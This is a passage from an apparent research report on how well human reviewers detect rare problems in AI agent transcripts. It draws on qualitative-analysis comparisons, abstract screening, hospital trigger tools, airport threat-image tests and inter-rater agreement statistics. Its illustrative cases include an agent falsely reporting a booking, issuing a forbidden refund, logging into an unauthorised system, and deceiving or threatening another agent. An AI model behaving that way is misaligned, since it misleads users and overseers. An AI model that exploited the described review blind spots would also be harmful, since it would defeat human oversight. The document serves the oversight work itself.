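The totals differ by two from the counts behind the published percentages (48 and 32), but the pattern is clear. The largest difference between the columns arose because the thematic team concentrated on problems and left out successes, such as the service producing its first full data report. Without those 15 findings, the thematic analysis would have overlapped with a little over 70% of the rapid team's findings instead of 63%.

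Simple misses were about equally common in both teams. The rapid team missed 11% of the thematic findings this way, and the thematic team missed 12% of the rapid ones. This suggests that an hour per transcript was enough time. But the rapid team had conducted the interviews, had clinical training and knew the service, while the thematic team worked from transcripts and a short briefing. Familiarity may have made up for what the rapid team lost by reading faster, and the study can't separate the effects of familiarity and speed.

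Familiarity also led the rapid team to hold back two findings, which concerned relationships and the performance of individuals. The researchers knew about both problems and agreed with the thematic team's account, but felt they could not raise them in a report for the service. They never discussed leaving them out. The problems got past selection and reading but were lost at judgement, much like the vague warnings about GPT-4o before its release. A company's own staff may be under similar pressure when they review its model.

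### Why neither list is complete

The rapid analysis found 79% of the thematic findings, but more than a third of the rapid findings had no match in the thematic report. Both lists were incomplete, so neither can serve as a reference set for the other. The thematic list also contained some errors. For example, the thematic team reported that regular meetings were helpful, but the rapid team had heard outside the interviews that the meetings were not working as intended.

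The two-reviewer method gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. If the teams' misses were independent, the rapid analysis would have found about 79% of everything there was to find, and the thematic analysis about 63%. Both would have missed about 8% (21% of 37%), so the two reports together would cover about 92%.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as a match. If only full matches counted, each team would have found roughly half of the total, and together they would have found 77%. If only simple misses counted as failures, the combined figure would be almost 99%. The method also requires a single count of shared findings, which this comparison doesn't provide because one team's finding often matched several of the other's, so that 83 rapid findings overlapped with 121 thematic ones.

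There is also good reason to doubt that the misses were independent. Both teams worked from the same conversations, so neither could report a problem that never came up in them. They had the same research objectives, and the thematic team filled in a report template supplied by the rapid team. All the researchers worked in the same university department. If both teams missed the same problems for these reasons, the 92% estimate would be too high. The thematic team's decision to leave out good news lowers the estimate, because the calculation counts those deliberate omissions as misses.

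The percentage also doesn't measure whether the missed findings mattered. Taylor and colleagues had hoped to ask people involved in the service, but the comparison took so long that the questions would have been many months out of date. They judged most of the gaps to be minor themselves, but identified one as important, which was that the rapid analysis had missed recommendations about training midwives in administrative and management skills.

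### When the same analysts do both

Two other comparisons report closer agreement than Taylor and colleagues did, but in both, some of the same people worked on the rapid and full analyses.

Gale and colleagues found no significant gaps when they compared their rapid themes with line-by-line coding. The five rapid themes from the pharmacists' interviews corresponded to eight codes in the framework, and the six from primary care staff corresponded to nine. They did not calculate an overlap percentage, and their comparison was lenient. For instance, the rapid theme "leadership support" corresponded to codes for leadership engagement and available resources. Themes that broad could match even if one analysis had missed most of the specific problems with leadership.

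Three of the four coders had also worked on the rapid analysis, so they knew its themes before they started coding. The same framework had shaped both the codebook and the interview questions, which in turn shaped the summary tables. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement between the two analyses is "not entirely unexpected".

Brown, Cigarroa Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a notes-based rapid qualitative analysis method to facilitate implementation*, compared rapid and traditional analysis in more detail, using ten interviews with parents and other carers of young patients about getting help with needs such as food and housing through a clinic or hospital. For the rapid analysis, interviewers filled in a notes template during the call or soon afterwards, which took about 30 minutes. A second analyst listened to the recordings, added anything missing and drew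 out themes. For the traditional analysis, two or three people coded each transcript, and the same second analyst turned the coded passages into themes.

The rapid analysis produced 72 themes and the traditional analysis produced 69. Of the traditional themes, 64 (92.8%) had at least a partial match in the rapid analysis, and the other five had none. Of the rapid themes, 69 (95.8%) had at least a partial match in the traditional analysis. Counting only full matches lowers these percentages slightly, to 88% and 89%.

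These percentages are much higher than those of Taylor and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about what rapid analysis misses. One person produced both sets of themes from the same ten conversations and then decided which themes matched. A problem that this analyst failed to recognise would probably be missing from both sets. Putting Brown and colleagues' figures into the two-reviewer formula would imply that the two analyses together missed less than 1% of the themes, but the formula assumes independent reviewers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and note that the rapid analysis deliberately focused on practical recommendations, which made agreement more likely.

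The difference between 79% and 93% can't show that the notes-based method is better than Hamilton's, because the two studies also differ in subject, in the breadth of their findings and, most importantly, in whether separate teams did the work. Taylor and colleagues' design is more relevant for estimating how much a different reviewer would have found, although they used only one dataset and the teams judged the matches themselves.

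### Where the hours go

In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the rapid analysis took 100 hours, about a fifth less than the 126.5 hours for the thematic analysis. The difference was much greater in the reading and sorting stage, which took the rapid team 48 hours and the thematic team 118.5. (The paper's abstract gives 43 and 116.5 hours, but those figures do not add up to its totals.) After preparation, the rapid team needed a little over an hour per transcript and the thematic team more than four.

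The rapid team then lost most of that advantage by spending 52 hours on interpretation and writing, compared with the thematic team's eight. The rapid team was using its method for the first time. It also worded its report carefully because the hospital would read it, whereas the thematic team was doing a desk exercise. Some of the thinking that coding requires may also have moved to the writing stage. Taylor and colleagues could not tell how much each of these factors contributed.

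For AI outputs, the reading stage is probably the better guide, since a rapid reviewer writes a short list of problems rather than a polished report. The rapid team spent about 40% as much time on that stage as the thematic team and ended up with 86% as many findings, which by this crude measure is about twice as many per hour. Taylor and colleagues caution that more findings are not necessarily better, and the rapid team's knowledge of the service would have helped it produce findings faster.

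*Rapid versus traditional qualitative analysis using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research* (Nevedal, Reardon and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of where the savings come from. The researchers evaluated a Veterans Health Administration scheme for spreading promising new practices between hospitals and clinics. They coded 57 interviews in full in 2017, then used a rapid method in 2019 on 72 shorter interviews from a later round. Each set contained about 50 hours of recordings.

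| Stage | Full coding, 2017 interviews (hours) | Rapid analysis, 2019 interviews (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 34 | 0.5 |
| Interviewing | 50 | 50 |
| Analysing each interview | 275 | 196 |
| Combining interviews from each site | 224 | 63 |
| Interpreting the results | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 683 | 409.5 |

The rapid method took 40% less time and saved $7,250 in transcription fees, but very little of this came from a faster first reading. The interviewer took notes during the call and entered them in the matrix straight afterwards. A second analyst listened to the whole recording and corrected the entries. These steps took almost four hours per hour of interview, including a discussion of any differences.

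Most of the saving came from the next stage. After full coding, the analysts had to collect each site's coded passages in a document and reread them all to write a summary. These documents averaged 108 pages and often repeated the same passage under several codes. The rapid method had already reduced the interviews to notes, so there was much less to reread.

Because the two methods were used on different interviews, nobody can calculate how far their findings overlapped. Nevedal and colleagues describe the final summaries as similar in depth and the methods as equally rigorous, but they say they assessed this only afterwards and had not planned the study to test it. The same two analysts worked on both rounds, so their experience of the first may have sped up the second. Later writers have overlooked these limits. *Rapid Deductive Qualitative Analysis in Implementation Science*, a training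 protocol from 2026, cites Nevedal and colleagues alongside Gale and Brown as finding that rapid and traditional methods produced consistent results, and gives this as a reason not to repeat the test.

### Speed against depth

The main argument for rapid analysis is that late findings may be useless. Gale and colleagues were working under a government policy that gave the remaining regions of the Veterans Health Administration six months to set up their own versions of the prescribing programme. The in-depth analysis took 69 days longer than the rapid one, more than a third of that period. When Nevedal and colleagues coded in full, they waited two to six weeks for transcripts. With the rapid method, they could report early results to the scheme's managers while interviews continued.

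Defenders of rapid analysis also argue that coding isn't the only rigorous way to analyse text. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a paper on common misunderstandings of qualitative research, argues that reviewers of academic work have come to treat line-by-line coding as proof of thoroughness, although other structured methods are equally valid. This is a fair objection to rejecting rapid analysis on principle, but only a comparison with full analysis can show how much a particular rapid analysis misses.

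Critics worry about what the summaries leave out. *Rapid Group Analysis Process*, which proposes a different way to speed up analysis, warns that working from summaries instead of transcripts may increase researchers' bias. It also objects that a ready-made framework or the interviewer's priorities largely determine what goes into the notes. Researchers who use rapid methods accept part of this criticism. Gale and colleagues say that summaries make it harder to judge how strongly a factor helped or hindered a programme, and Nevedal and colleagues warn that relying too much on a framework can hide whatever lies outside it. Taylor and colleagues would not use rapid analysis to explore complex questions in detail, such as how individuals experience an event.

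The disagreement is largely about whether researchers already know what they are looking for. If managers want to know whether staff need more training, an analyst can add a training heading to the template and find most of the relevant comments quickly. The template has no heading for a problem nobody has thought of yet. Taylor and colleagues dealt with this by also recording issues that did not fit their template, and Nevedal and colleagues added their own codes to the framework. The training protocol recommends slower methods when researchers need to investigate new concepts in depth.

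Full coding doesn't remove this difficulty. Gale and colleagues' coders used a codebook drawn from the same framework as their interview questions, so both analyses could have missed a subject outside it. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the rapid team produced five of the six unmatched findings that required inferring something participants hadn't said. One was that new support workers might fail a training module and leave the service short of qualified staff. This suggests that rapid analysis isn't always shallower, though the team's knowledge of the service probably mattered more than its method.

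### What carries over to AI transcripts

The comparisons suggest that rapid analysis can find the main ways an AI agent fails. Suppose a team has 30 transcripts from the flight-booking agent and wants to know what commonly goes wrong. It could write a template with fields for what the customer requested, which tools the agent used, whether the agent followed the fare rules, whether its final message matched the booking record, and anything else that looked odd. A reviewer who filled in the template for every transcript would probably find much the same common failures as a team that coded every line, in perhaps half the time.

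The case is much weaker for rare problems, because two analyses can overlap heavily even when one has a poor detection rate. In a set of 22 interviews, about the number of transcripts Taylor and colleagues had, a theme that comes up in 30% of interviews would appear in six or seven on average. An analyst who notices it only half the time has a 97% chance of finding it at least once, and an analyst who notices it 90% of the time is almost certain to find it. The two would look equally good on that theme, but for an issue that comes up in a single interview, their chances are 50% and 90%.

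Suppose the set contains 80 of these common themes and 20 issues that each come up only once. On average, the less attentive analyst would match 89% of the other's findings while missing half of the one-off issues. The published overlaps of 79% and 93% are therefore compatible with a method that misses half of the one-off issues. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues report overlap by the number of interviews each finding came from, so their data can't rule this out.

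Safety problems are often more like the one-off issues. A forbidden refund may occur once in 500 bookings, and that one instance may be all the evidence in the set. Rapid qualitative analysis tends to filter out such cases by design, because the analyst records the main issues and looks for patterns across interviews. Among other details, the rapid team left out that aromatherapy oils are expensive, which mattered little. A reviewer of AI transcripts who applied the same standard might leave out the only sign that an agent had logged in to a system it was not supposed to use.

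Interview sets are also small enough to read in full. All four research teams covered every interview in the sets they analysed, so none of them could miss a finding by skipping an interview. The overlap figures therefore don't measure the problems that reviewers of deployed models miss because they didn't select the outputs containing them.

The time per transcript differs just as much. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Taylor and colleagues' rapid analysts could read everything and still have time for notes. At an hour each, the 300 booking transcripts would take more than seven working weeks. The rapid reviewer in that example had one day, or 96 seconds per transcript. None of the four comparisons tested a pace close to that, or even to eight minutes per transcript.

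None of these studies tested a reader working alone either. Gale and colleagues had a senior researcher review the summaries, and Brown and Nevedal had a second analyst listen to the recordings. Taylor and colleagues' two rapid analysts reviewed each other's notes, and a third researcher helped check the report. Nevedal and colleagues consider the second analyst a potentially essential safeguard for less experienced teams.

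Interviews are also easier to review than AI transcripts. The interviewer asks people what went wrong, they usually say so, and the template follows the order of the questions. When an AI agent falsely reports a booking, the transcript doesn't state that the report is false, so the reviewer has to spot the discrepancy unaided. Tests in which people search quickly for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, are closer to that task than reviewing interviews about a home birth service.

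Nevedal and colleagues suggest that a team could save more time by having the second analyst cover only the first ten interviews or a random sample. This would suit AI transcripts well. In a review of 300 transcripts, a second person who read 30 of them without seeing the first reviewer's notes would add about a tenth to the reading time. The overlap between their lists of problems would give a first estimate of how much each reviewer misses, at least for common ones.

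## Fast searches for rare problems in medicine, research screening and airport security

The comparisons of rapid and full analysis could not show which findings were right, because nobody had an independent list of correct answers. Three other fields come closer to having one. Researchers compiling medical evidence, hospital staff looking for harm to patients, and airport security officers all search quickly through many items for the few that matter. Investigators have scored their work against a fuller search or planted targets.

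### One reader or two for research abstracts

A systematic review gathers all the published studies on a question. It begins with a database search that can return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Reviewers read each title and abstract, discard the records that clearly don't qualify and get the full text of the rest. Handbooks recommend that two people screen every record independently, but teams short of time often use only one.

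Abstract screening moves at a pace similar to that of rapid review. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites an estimate of 54 seconds per abstract for each reviewer, compared with 96 seconds per transcript in the booking example.

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues measured what a second reader adds in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). They recruited 280 volunteers from 60 countries through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for sorting research records. After a training exercise, each volunteer received 100 abstracts to judge against written criteria, with no time limit. Not everyone finished, but the group made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. The study checked these decisions against two published systematic reviews, one on a drug treatment and one on public health.

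| | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Irrelevant studies wrongly kept | 20.8% | 31.3% |

The trial randomly assigned volunteers to topics, but it did not assign them to read alone or in pairs. The researchers instead calculated the two-reader figures from the volunteers' separate decisions. If two readers' mistakes were independent, both would miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%, of the relevant studies. That is well within the margin of error of the 2.5% in the table, so most of the misses look like individual slips rather than blind spots that all the volunteers shared.

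The second reader also added false alarms. This happens when a team keeps every record that either reader would keep, a rule that *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* calls "safety first". In ordinary double screening, the two readers settle disagreements before a record goes any further. Suppose ten of the 300 booking transcripts contain a problem. At the trial's rates, one reader would find about nine of them and wrongly flag 60 others. Two readers would find nearly all ten, but the team would have 91 false alarms to check.

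Professional reviewers miss less on average. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) combined four evaluations in which nine reviewers did 23 screenings alone. Reviewers missed a median of 5% of relevant studies, but individual results ranged from zero to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience.

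Two reviewers screened the same three sets of records on food and public health, and one missed four of the 73 relevant studies while the other missed 21. The second reviewer had a master's degree in public health and over two years of screening experience. This reviewer's omissions would have substantially changed the results of all three reviews, while the first reviewer's would have made little or no difference. Both did best on the review with the narrowest question, and Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that vague questions lead to misses because they leave too much to interpretation.

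The miss rates in these evaluations are probably too low. In three of the four, the answer key was the list of studies that two screeners had agreed on, so a relevant study that both overlooked did not count as missed. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, a follow-up by the same research group, pooled the results of three single screeners to make its answer key, so it has a similar weakness.

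Two projects with volunteer crowds also suggest that reviewers miss more relevant studies when the criteria are harder to apply. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, a crowd working to a 48-hour deadline wrongly rejected four of 109 relevant studies, or 3.7%. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a crowd missed 14 of 123, or 11%. The second project's researchers blamed the misses on complicated criteria and a training module with only five practice records.

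The trial's 13% is a reasonable first guess for a short chat that a trained reader checks against clear written criteria, but it is probably too optimistic for an agent's transcript. An abstract is usually a few hundred words and is meant to tell readers what the study is about. An agent's transcript can run to 12,000 words, and the agent may claim to have followed the fare rules when it did not. The volunteers also worked from a list of criteria, whereas a rapid reviewer often has to decide what counts as a problem while reading.

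Reviewers of AI outputs could still borrow two practices from abstract screening. They could pass doubtful cases to a slower second stage instead of deciding at once, and they could use a second reader selectively. According to *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, teams that let one reader reject an abstract only when it failed several criteria, or an objective one, still found 98% to 100% of the relevant studies. For the booking agent, one reader could safely rule out a forbidden refund in any transcript with no refund call. A second reader could then focus on the transcripts where the agent issued a refund and the rules were open to interpretation.

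### Hospital charts and a list of warning signs

Patients' medical records, or charts, are much longer than abstracts, and reading every chart in full takes too long for hospitals to do routinely. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, therefore developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003. It limits the time a reviewer spends on each chart and directs them to warning signs called triggers.

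The tool lists 47 to 55 triggers, grouped by type of care. A trigger might be an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. Hospitals usually draw a random sample of charts, and two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for triggers in set parts of each chart, such as the discharge summary and the medication record. When they find one, they investigate whether medical care injured the patient (an adverse event). A doctor then checks their conclusions.

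Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater …*, compared the tool with two common alternatives, voluntary staff reporting systems and the Patient Safety Indicators, on 795 charts from three US hospitals. The indicators are an automated search of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave. Together the three methods detected 393 adverse events, of which the trigger tool found 354, the indicators 35 and voluntary reports four.

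The tool's 90% share of that total is not a detection rate, because the total omits any event that all three methods missed. The AHRQ, the US health agency that publishes the Patient Safety Indicators, blurred this point in a later summary by describing the 393 as events found by expert chart review. Classen and colleagues did have a stricter test at one hospital, where a team led by a doctor independently reviewed the patients' complete records:

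| Method | Patients with an adverse event whom it identified | Patients without one whom it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Automated search of a larger set of codes | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 100% |

This is the best evidence in any of the three fields that people can find most problems in long records without reading everything. But the first column counts patients, and a patient with several adverse events counts as identified if the reviewers found just one. Affected patients averaged about 1.5 events, so the detection rate for individual events may have been lower. In general surgery, *Predictive Power of the "Trigger Tool" for the detection of adverse events* reports a lower rate of 86%, with 93.6% of unaffected cases correctly cleared.

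The comparison also doesn't show how much of the success came from the list of triggers, because nobody read the same charts at the same speed without one. Classen and colleagues used four primary reviewers and two doctors. Adverse events were also common, affecting a third of admissions. Reviewers who find something in every third chart have less reason to lose concentration than someone looking for one forbidden refund in 500 bookings.

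Studies have found fairly good agreement between the tool's reviewers. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review in which reviewers agreed on 83% to 94% of judgements, with an average kappa of 0.65. Sharek, Parry and Goldmann (2011), in *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time*, found satisfactory agreement between hospitals' own reviewers and outside ones.

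Agreement can look high because a trigger is rare. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, researchers checked charts a second time for the triggers of an older, related method. Average agreement between the two checks was 90%, but average kappa was only 0.42. For the trigger "adverse drug reaction", the first check marked two charts out of about 100 and the second marked six, and the counts imply that no chart was marked both times. Agreement was still 92% because both checks left nearly all the charts unmarked, but kappa was slightly below zero.

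Results also vary widely between hospitals. In *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method*, 71 teams in Sicily reviewed 14,706 charts and found adverse events in 6.6% of them, a fifth of the US rate. The patients and hospitals differed, but the reviewers may also have differed in what they noticed or counted. Published rates vary so much that Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) did a meta-analysis, *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*. A team that wants to compare how common problems are in two AI models should therefore have the same people review both.

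The method would be easy to adapt for the booking agent. Triggers could include a refund call without an earlier check of the fare rules, a log-in to an unfamiliar system, a customer who repeats an objection, or a final message that confirms a booking without a reservation number. The reviewer would go straight to these points and read the surrounding steps. A program could find some of them, although the poor results of the code searches suggest that it would need the full transcript, not just summary labels.

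Many clinical triggers exist because a doctor or nurse noticed a problem and responded, for instance by giving an antidote. That advantage would be hard to reproduce with AI agents, because when an agent falsely reports success, the transcript may contain no such response. Reviewers would still need to read some transcripts without triggers. In the Harvard study, researchers found two adverse events in charts that had no trigger at either check.

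### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have found in experiments that people can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants typically look for an object among similar ones, such as a letter T among Ls or a gun in an X-ray image of a bag, and say whether it is there. The researchers vary only how often it appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), and later researchers call it the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more.

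An increase of that size would matter for transcript review. Suppose a reviewer notices 90% of problems in a practice set where half the transcripts contain one, but only 60% in real traffic, where problems are rare. If a problem appears in 0.1% of real transcripts, the reviewer's chance of finding at least one case in 500 would be 26%, but a team that tested the reviewer only on the practice set would estimate 36%.

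Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably, but they required more evidence before saying that a target was present. This criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Similarly, someone who reviews booking transcripts might accept an agent's doubtful excuse for a refund more readily after a hundred transcripts with nothing wrong.

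Distraction may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Shorter sessions might help a distracted reviewer, while one who has become too ready to pass a transcript may need reminders of what a problem looks like.

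The laboratory results may overstate the effect on reviewers of AI outputs. The shift in criterion was larger when researchers told participants after every answer whether they were right. People learn to expect nothing from such feedback, because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Transcript reviewers rarely get any feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

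Without feedback, reviewers can also make the opposite error and flag too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories. As examples of one category became rarer, people started to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who finds no serious problems all morning might start to record clumsy answers as harmful, so the afternoon's count would not be comparable with the morning's. The effect occurred less reliably in search tasks than in sorting tasks, and judging transcripts involves both.

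Abstract screening also suggests that rarity does not always cause many misses. In one of the evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues reviewed, only 1.4% of 12,477 records were relevant studies, yet an experienced reviewer working alone missed just one of the 169. Abstract screeners can easily send a doubtful record for a full reading, so they may be less inclined to answer "absent". Most of the visual experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, where many safety problems in AI outputs are likely to fall.

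Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing searchers down and giving each one a partner. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. Evidence on having two people search is mixed. A second searcher catches some of the first one's misses, but may also miss more targets when they are rare.

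### Fictitious threats in airport luggage

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scattering extra planted targets through a search task would help. Students looked for letters that appeared in about 10% of ordinary trials. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a target, usually followed by feedback. In an experiment with 81 students, the added trials raised the detection rate in the ordinary trials from 69% to 74%, with almost no false alarms.

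When students looked for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain the difference. Becker and colleagues caution that the targets were very simple, and that planting varied examples of a broad category such as weapons might help people find other members of it.

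For AI review, this means that a detection rate measured with one kind of planted flaw may not apply to others. If a team plants forbidden refunds, its reviewers will probably get better at noticing those, but they may still overlook false claims that a flight is booked.

Airports already use planted targets routinely. A system called Threat Image Projection adds fictitious guns, explosives and other threats to X-ray images of real bags. The officer has to identify the threat and call for a search, and then learns at once that the image was a test. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Security* (2016), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires officers whose scores fall below a target percentage to take further training.

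The public record doesn't show how many planted threats the officers find. GAO withheld the scores because they were incomplete and security-sensitive. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database, partly because new machines had incompatible software and old ones could not upload data automatically. TSA had not analysed the results nationally because it saw the system mainly as a tool for local managers. TSA agreed to GAO's recommendations to collect complete data and look for national trends.

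Even complete scores would be hard to interpret. TSA may replace an image that officers nearly always detect with a harder one, and it reconsiders images they often miss in case those are unrealistically hard. This makes sense for training, but it means the average score depends partly on which images TSA keeps. A team that seeds flaws in transcripts would face the same choice, and could track its detection rate over time only if it kept some flaws at a constant difficulty.

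TSA also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Local staff ran about 6,500 of these tests a year, and in 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test independently at 40 airports. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests, so the pass rates from the local tests had probably overstated their performance. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the officers would not recognise.

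*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners. That figure probably comes from the 2015 tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. According to GAO, those tests assessed the limits of the machines and procedures as well as the officers' work, so they can't show how often an attentive person overlooks a visible weapon.

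Airport officers also get much more training than most people who read AI outputs. US law requires 40 hours of classroom training, 60 hours on the job and a certification test before they screen passengers. Any threat in an image is on the screen in front of them, while a transcript reviewer may have to compare two passages thousands of words apart to find a problem.

Tests are also hard to keep secret in AI review. Reviewers could spot planted transcripts by an invented customer name, an unusual date or a style that differs from real traffic. Those who learned to do this would score well without getting better at finding real problems. A team could check for this by asking reviewers to guess which transcripts were planted, or by having someone outside the team prepare a second set and comparing scores on the two sets.

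## How often reviewers of AI outputs agree with each other

Real transcripts have no planted flaws to check reviewers' answers against, so researchers usually report how often two reviewers agreed. In studies from 2026, agreement ranged from perfect to little better than chance. Some of that variation comes from differences in the reviewers and the questions they answered, and some comes from how researchers calculated agreement.

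### How 98% agreement can hide a 50% miss rate

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts. Each flags 20, and 10 of the flags are on the same transcripts:

| | B flagged | B did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 10 | 10 |
| A did not flag | 10 | 970 |

Two reviewers gave the same label to 980 of 1,000 transcripts, or 98%, but 970 of those were transcripts that neither of them flagged. Both reviewers flagged the other 10, and each also flagged 10 that the other did not. If all the flags are right, each reviewer missed half of the problems the other found.

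Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the reviewers would agree if each handed out the same number of flags at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer flags 2% of transcripts and passes 98%. By chance, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of them and both would pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so chance agreement is 0.9608. Observed agreement is 0.98, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

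If B had flagged nothing, the two would still have agreed on 98% of transcripts, because they would differ only on A's 20 flags, but kappa would be zero. If each had instead flagged 500 transcripts, with 490 in common, agreement would again be 98%, and kappa would be 0.96.

A team should also report agreement on the flagged cases. One way to calculate it is to double the number of shared flags and divide by both reviewers' flags combined, which gives 20/40, or 50%. When problems are rare, kappa is close to this figure, but the 50% is easier to interpret. Both are imprecise when there are few flags. Ten matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, even though the reviewers did 2,000 readings between them.

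Kappa also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose two reviewers each notice 80% of problems and wrongly flag 2% of clean transcripts, and their mistakes are independent. If half the transcripts contain a problem, the reviewers agree on 82% of all transcripts, with a kappa of 0.63. If only 1% do, agreement rises to 96% but kappa falls to 0.22, even though neither reviewer has changed. A kappa measured on a test set full of problems is therefore a poor predictor of the kappa on real traffic, where problems are rarer.

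*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in mostly AI-written scenarios. Two students checked whether 160 of the scenarios were realistic, carried the right risk label and gave the agent suitable tools. They agreed on whether a scenario passed in 147 cases, or 91.9%. But they gave 13 fails between them and disagreed 13 times, so they never failed the same scenario, and kappa would be zero or slightly negative.

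*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) reports the same pattern between an automatic detector and a human reviewer. The detector looked for runs in which an agent had re-checked a calculator's answer. It matched the reviewer's label on 67 of 81 runs (82.7%), but kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer found a re-check in just six runs, so a detector that never reported one would have matched more labels, 75 of 81. The reviewer or the detector marked a re-check in 18 runs, but both did so in only four.

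Raw agreement can be just as misleading when nearly every output has a problem. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether a counsellor's replies were harmful in 100 dialogues, and an AI judge agreed with them 77.9% to 86.8% of the time. The paper calls this strong alignment, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39, which is "fair" on a widely used scale. The dialogues covered seven categories of harmful counselling, so the experts and the AI judge probably marked most of them as harmful.

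### Agreement between people in studies of AI agents

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied smartphone-operating agents at single moments when the next tap could be safe or unsafe. For example, a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. Stopping to ask the user is labelled safe, and tapping the subscription button is labelled unsafe. A third label covers agents that do nothing relevant, such as tapping elsewhere on the screen.

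Two product specialists from the internet industry each labeled 198 of these actions. They saw the user's instruction, the recent steps, the screenshot and a written rule about what the agent could do without asking. The researchers hid the model's name, the automatic score and the other specialist's labels. The two specialists agreed on 86.1% of the 158 representative actions (kappa 0.78) and 85.0% of the 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75).

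Jia and colleagues had four students with a background in AI, working in two pairs, label 160 whole runs as safe or unsafe. In each run, a simulated user spent up to four turns pressing the agent to overstep its authority. Paired students gave the same label to 128 of the runs (80.0%). Jia and colleagues don't report kappa, which can't be calculated without the number of unsafe labels. It would be 0.60 if each student called half their runs unsafe, but about 0.38 if each called 80% unsafe.

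Agreement was much lower in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In its main tests, one AI agent tried to get another to approve a flawed proposal by persuading, deceiving or threatening it. The researchers recruited 247 people through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, and told them they did not need to be experts. The participants rated 300 transcripts, 53 of which had two raters.

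The raters first answered up to four yes/no questions about each transcript, such as whether the agent had made a threat. Two raters gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. The raters then judged whether an AI scorer had correctly classified particular statements, and agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14. Kappa was lower on the second task despite the higher raw agreement because raters accepted most of the scorer's findings, which made agreement by chance more likely. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement on the first task and 72% on the second.

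The table adds the results from two people who labeled transcripts for Adeniji and colleagues without seeing any earlier labels:

| Reviewers | What they judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two app specialists | A phone agent's next action, representative cases | 86.1% of 158 | 0.78 |
| Two app specialists | A phone agent's next action, borderline cases | 85.0% of 40 | 0.75 |
| Two pairs of AI students | Whether a whole run was safe | 80.0% of 160 | Not reported |
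| Two annotators | Whether an agent recovered from a wrong tool result | 100% of 20 | 1.00 |
| Two annotators | Whether an agent verified a tool result | 75% of 40 | 0.29 |
| Paid non-experts | Yes/no questions about an agent's conduct | 68% of 198 | 0.27 |
| Paid non-experts | Whether an AI scorer's findings were correct | 76% of 397 | 0.14 |

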